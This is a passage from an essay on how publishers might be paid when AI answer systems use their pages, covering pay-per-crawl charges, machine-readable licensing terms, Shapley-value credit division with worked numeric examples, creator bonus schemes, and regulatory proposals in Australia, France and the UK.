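A charge per crawl needs no negotiation. Cloudflare began testing one in July 2025. The site's owner sets a price, and a crawler whose operator hasn't agreed to pay gets a "payment required" message instead of the page. The charge doesn't depend on how often the copy is used, however. At one cent per fetch, a company that stored Thys's article and used it in 5,000 answers would pay one cent. A site also couldn't impose the charge on Google's main crawler without risking the site's place in Google's search results.

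A site can also publish its terms in a form that crawlers can read. Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched in September 2025 with support from Reddit and Yahoo, does this with a link in robots.txt. The owner can ask for credit, a fee per crawl or a fee each time an answer uses the page. *terms.txt* proposes something similar. A small site can easily state a price this way, but a crawler that ignores robots.txt can ignore the price too.

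### Dividing money by contribution

When an answer draws on several pages, someone has to decide how much each page contributed. Economists often use the Shapley value for this kind of problem. It takes every order in which the sources could have arrived, works out how much each one added when it came in, and averages the results. For two sources, A and B, where v is the value of an answer written from the sources in brackets, A's share is

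½ × v(A) + ½ × [v(A and B) − v(B)].

Suppose a resident asks how Plymouth is coping with the cost of snow, and a system can use the Independent's article and the town's budget page. An answer using only the article scores 60 out of 100, and one using only the budget page scores 40. An answer using both pages scores 80 rather than 100 because their information overlaps.

| Order | Added by the article | Added by the budget page |
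|---|---|---|
| Article first | 60 | 20 |
| Budget page first | 40 | 40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 30 |

If the answer earned eight cents for its sources, the Independent would get five and the town three.

The method works badly when one page copies another. If the budget page were instead a copy of the article, an answer would score 60 using either page or both. Each page would get 30 points, so the copyist would earn as much as the newspaper. A website that posted three copies would take 45 of the 60 points. To prevent this, someone would have to identify the original before dividing the money.

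Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Ten pages can be combined in 1,024 ways, and the system would need to write and grade an answer for nearly all of them. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025) reduce the work by grouping similar documents and calculating a value for each group. On summaries of Amazon product reviews, their method was more accurate than standard approximations that used the same amount of computation. *MaxShapley* (2025) treats an answer as a list of points and judges each point by the page that best supports it, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of pages. On three sets of test questions, its results were close to exact Shapley values, and it used as little as an eighth of the resources that earlier methods needed for the same accuracy.

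These tests show that dividing credit for a grounded answer is affordable. They don't show that publishers would accept the division, or that payments would lead to more reporting. The division depends on how the system scores an answer, so an AI company that chose the scoring method would also be choosing whom to pay. A source's contribution to an answer also doesn't measure the cost of reporting, since a reporter can spend months getting records that may add one sentence.

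Dividing credit for training is much harder. As Chaimanowong explains, a Shapley calculation often means retraining the model on different parts of its data, which is practical only when the credit is split among a few large suppliers. Another method needs less computation and estimates how the model would change if one document were weighted slightly differently, but researchers disagree about whether it works for large models.

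### Paying for what AI undersupplies

Chaimanowong models a bonus scheme for platforms where people earn money from the work they post, such as video or image sites. Each creator can make something by hand at a cost, generate something with AI for free, or leave. AI tends to produce too much of some kinds of content and too little of others. The platform pays a bonus to creators whose work earns more than a certain amount, without tracing anyone's influence on an AI model. Work in undersupplied areas earns more, so the platform doesn't need to know who used AI.

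In the model, a piece of content earns (p/q)^α before the platform takes its cut, where p is the share of the audience that wants that kind of content, q is the amount available relative to the whole audience, and α measures how strongly earnings respond to scarcity. As an invented example, suppose α is 0.5 and 80% of the audience wants national news while 20% wants local news, but AI writes 95% national and 5% local. If everyone uses AI, a national story earns √(0.80/0.95) ≈ 0.92 and a local one earns √(0.20/0.05) = 2.

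Suppose creators keep half of these amounts and writing by hand costs 0.6. A local writer would make 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 by hand and an average of about 0.49 with AI, so the writer uses AI. If any story that earns its creator more than 0.9 also gets a bonus of 0.1, the writer would make 0.50 by hand. The writer would make only slightly more than before with AI, because it rarely produces a local story. Some local writers therefore go back to writing by hand, until local stories are common enough that each earns less.

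Chaimanowong finds that a scheme like this can raise both the platform's profit and the amount of valuable human work. But it would be hard to apply to AI answers, because it uses earnings to measure what the audience values, and an answer that replaces visits reduces the earnings of the page that supplied it. The article on the storm might look worthless because readers had already got its main fact from an AI answer.

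### Who gets paid

| Scheme | Large publishers | Small newsrooms | Unpaid contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated licence | Most likely to get one | Probably only through a group | The site's owner gets the money |
| Revenue share | Larger sums, if they join | Small sums, if admitted | The site's owner gets the money |
| Charge per crawl | Yes, if crawlers pay | Yes, if crawlers pay | The site's owner gets the money |
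| Shapley division | Many answers, often with overlapping sources | A high share of few answers | Possible, if the company credits each post |
| Bonus above a threshold | Those with scarce, popular work | Those with scarce work, if readers still visit | Only on platforms that pay creators |

Small newsrooms would do best to bargain together, as composers do through collecting societies. Governments could also create a licence with a fee set by law. Chaimanowong notes that the European Union has considered such a licence, which could bring payment to independent creators whom private deals leave out.

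Volunteers who write for a site may get nothing from a payment deal, because the site signs it. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year, and the people who wrote the posts got no share. They can't use Google's opt-out either, because only the site's operator can set it. Wikipedia's licence lets anyone reuse its articles if they give credit, so its editors can't charge for reuse, though the Wikimedia Foundation sells companies faster and more reliable access. Volunteers might care more about recognition and new editors than about money, in which case payment wouldn't replace what they lose when readers stop coming.

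### Whether governments should require payment

Some governments want to make platforms pay for news. In April 2026 Australia's government proposed charging large platforms 2.25% of their Australian revenue if they don't sign deals with news publishers, according to PPC Land. France's competition authority has required Google to negotiate in good faith over the EU press publishers' right. It fined Google in 2024, partly because publishers couldn't keep their articles out of the company's Bard chatbot without affecting how Google displayed them elsewhere.

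The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues against using competition law to secure opt-outs or payment for publishers. It accepts that AI Overviews reduce clicks, and that publishers have better evidence now than they had against snippets. But it wants courts and legislatures to decide first whether AI companies need permission under copyright law, since a regulator that arranges payment may be making those companies pay for something they can legally do for free.

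ICLE also describes three cases in which publishers would lose readers but competition law could do little. A new company with no market power might write the summaries. Google might offer them in a separate app where it isn't dominant. Or Google might pay only the publishers it finds most useful, which isn't illegal in itself. ICLE concludes that competition authorities should be more concerned for rival AI companies, which can't put their answers at the top of Google's results.

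Publishers reply that they can't bargain with Google because they depend on it too much to leave. Some respondents told the CMA that overviews are now so prominent that an opt-out would change little, and asked it to move faster on fair terms, including payment. Others wanted Google to ask permission before using their pages. One respondent called for compulsory licensing, arguing that Google's bargaining power had undermined the right the EU gave publishers to refuse or charge. The CMA expects its controls to help publishers negotiate, and says it will bring forward further measures if they are needed for a "fair exchange of value".

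ICLE's first two cases are weaker objections to the opt-out than they look. A newspaper can block a new chatbot without losing the visitors Google sends it, so it doesn't need a regulator's help to refuse. Google's dominance in search made refusal harmful to newspapers, and that is a competition problem whatever copyright law says about training. The objections are stronger against compulsory payment. A newspaper that can refuse freely may still get a low offer because twenty others cover the same election, and being easy to replace isn't evidence that Google abused its power. A government that wants to fund reporting could do so openly, for instance through a levy that also covers chatbots.

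A compulsory fee can also lead a platform to withdraw a service, as Spain's did with Google News. Google would be much less likely to abandon AI answers altogether, but it could stop using the pages it has to pay for.

### Why payment doesn't stop overuse

Several AI answer systems can draw on the same newspaper, and payment doesn't necessarily make any of them draw on it less. Suppose five companies use a newspaper, and one of them earns one cent more from a full answer than from a short answer with a link. The full answer loses the newspaper a visit, which means slightly less reporting later and costs each of the five companies 0.4 cents. The company gives the full answer because it still gains 0.6 cents, even though the five together lose one cent.

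A charge of 0.7 cents for each full answer would change that decision, but a flat annual licence wouldn't, because the company pays the same fee however it answers. If the newspaper spent the money on reporting, full answers would also do less damage. But nobody knows the right price, and the newspaper would have to trust the company's count of its answers. Any company that paid would also be funding reporting whose facts its rivals could take from other pages for free, so each company has a reason to let the others pay.

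Reducing what publishers lose by opting out could restrain a company more than a flat fee does. In *When Search Eats the Web*, the best publishers leave once the extraction rate passes 1 − (ω − κ)/r, where κ is the loss from leaving. With the values used earlier (r = 1, ω = 0.6 and κ = 0.3), that happens at 0.70. If a rule like the UK's cut κ to 0.1, they would leave at 0.50, and a middling publisher that previously had no reason to leave would do so at 0.60. A single short-sighted system would then limit extraction to 0.50 to keep its best sources, and the crawlable web would settle at 2/3 of its maximum size instead of 1/3.

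That result depends on publishers having another way to earn money. The example assumes that they can make 60% as much from subscriptions, licences and direct readers as they would from full search traffic. If they could make only 10% as much, leaving would never be worthwhile, even at the lower cost.
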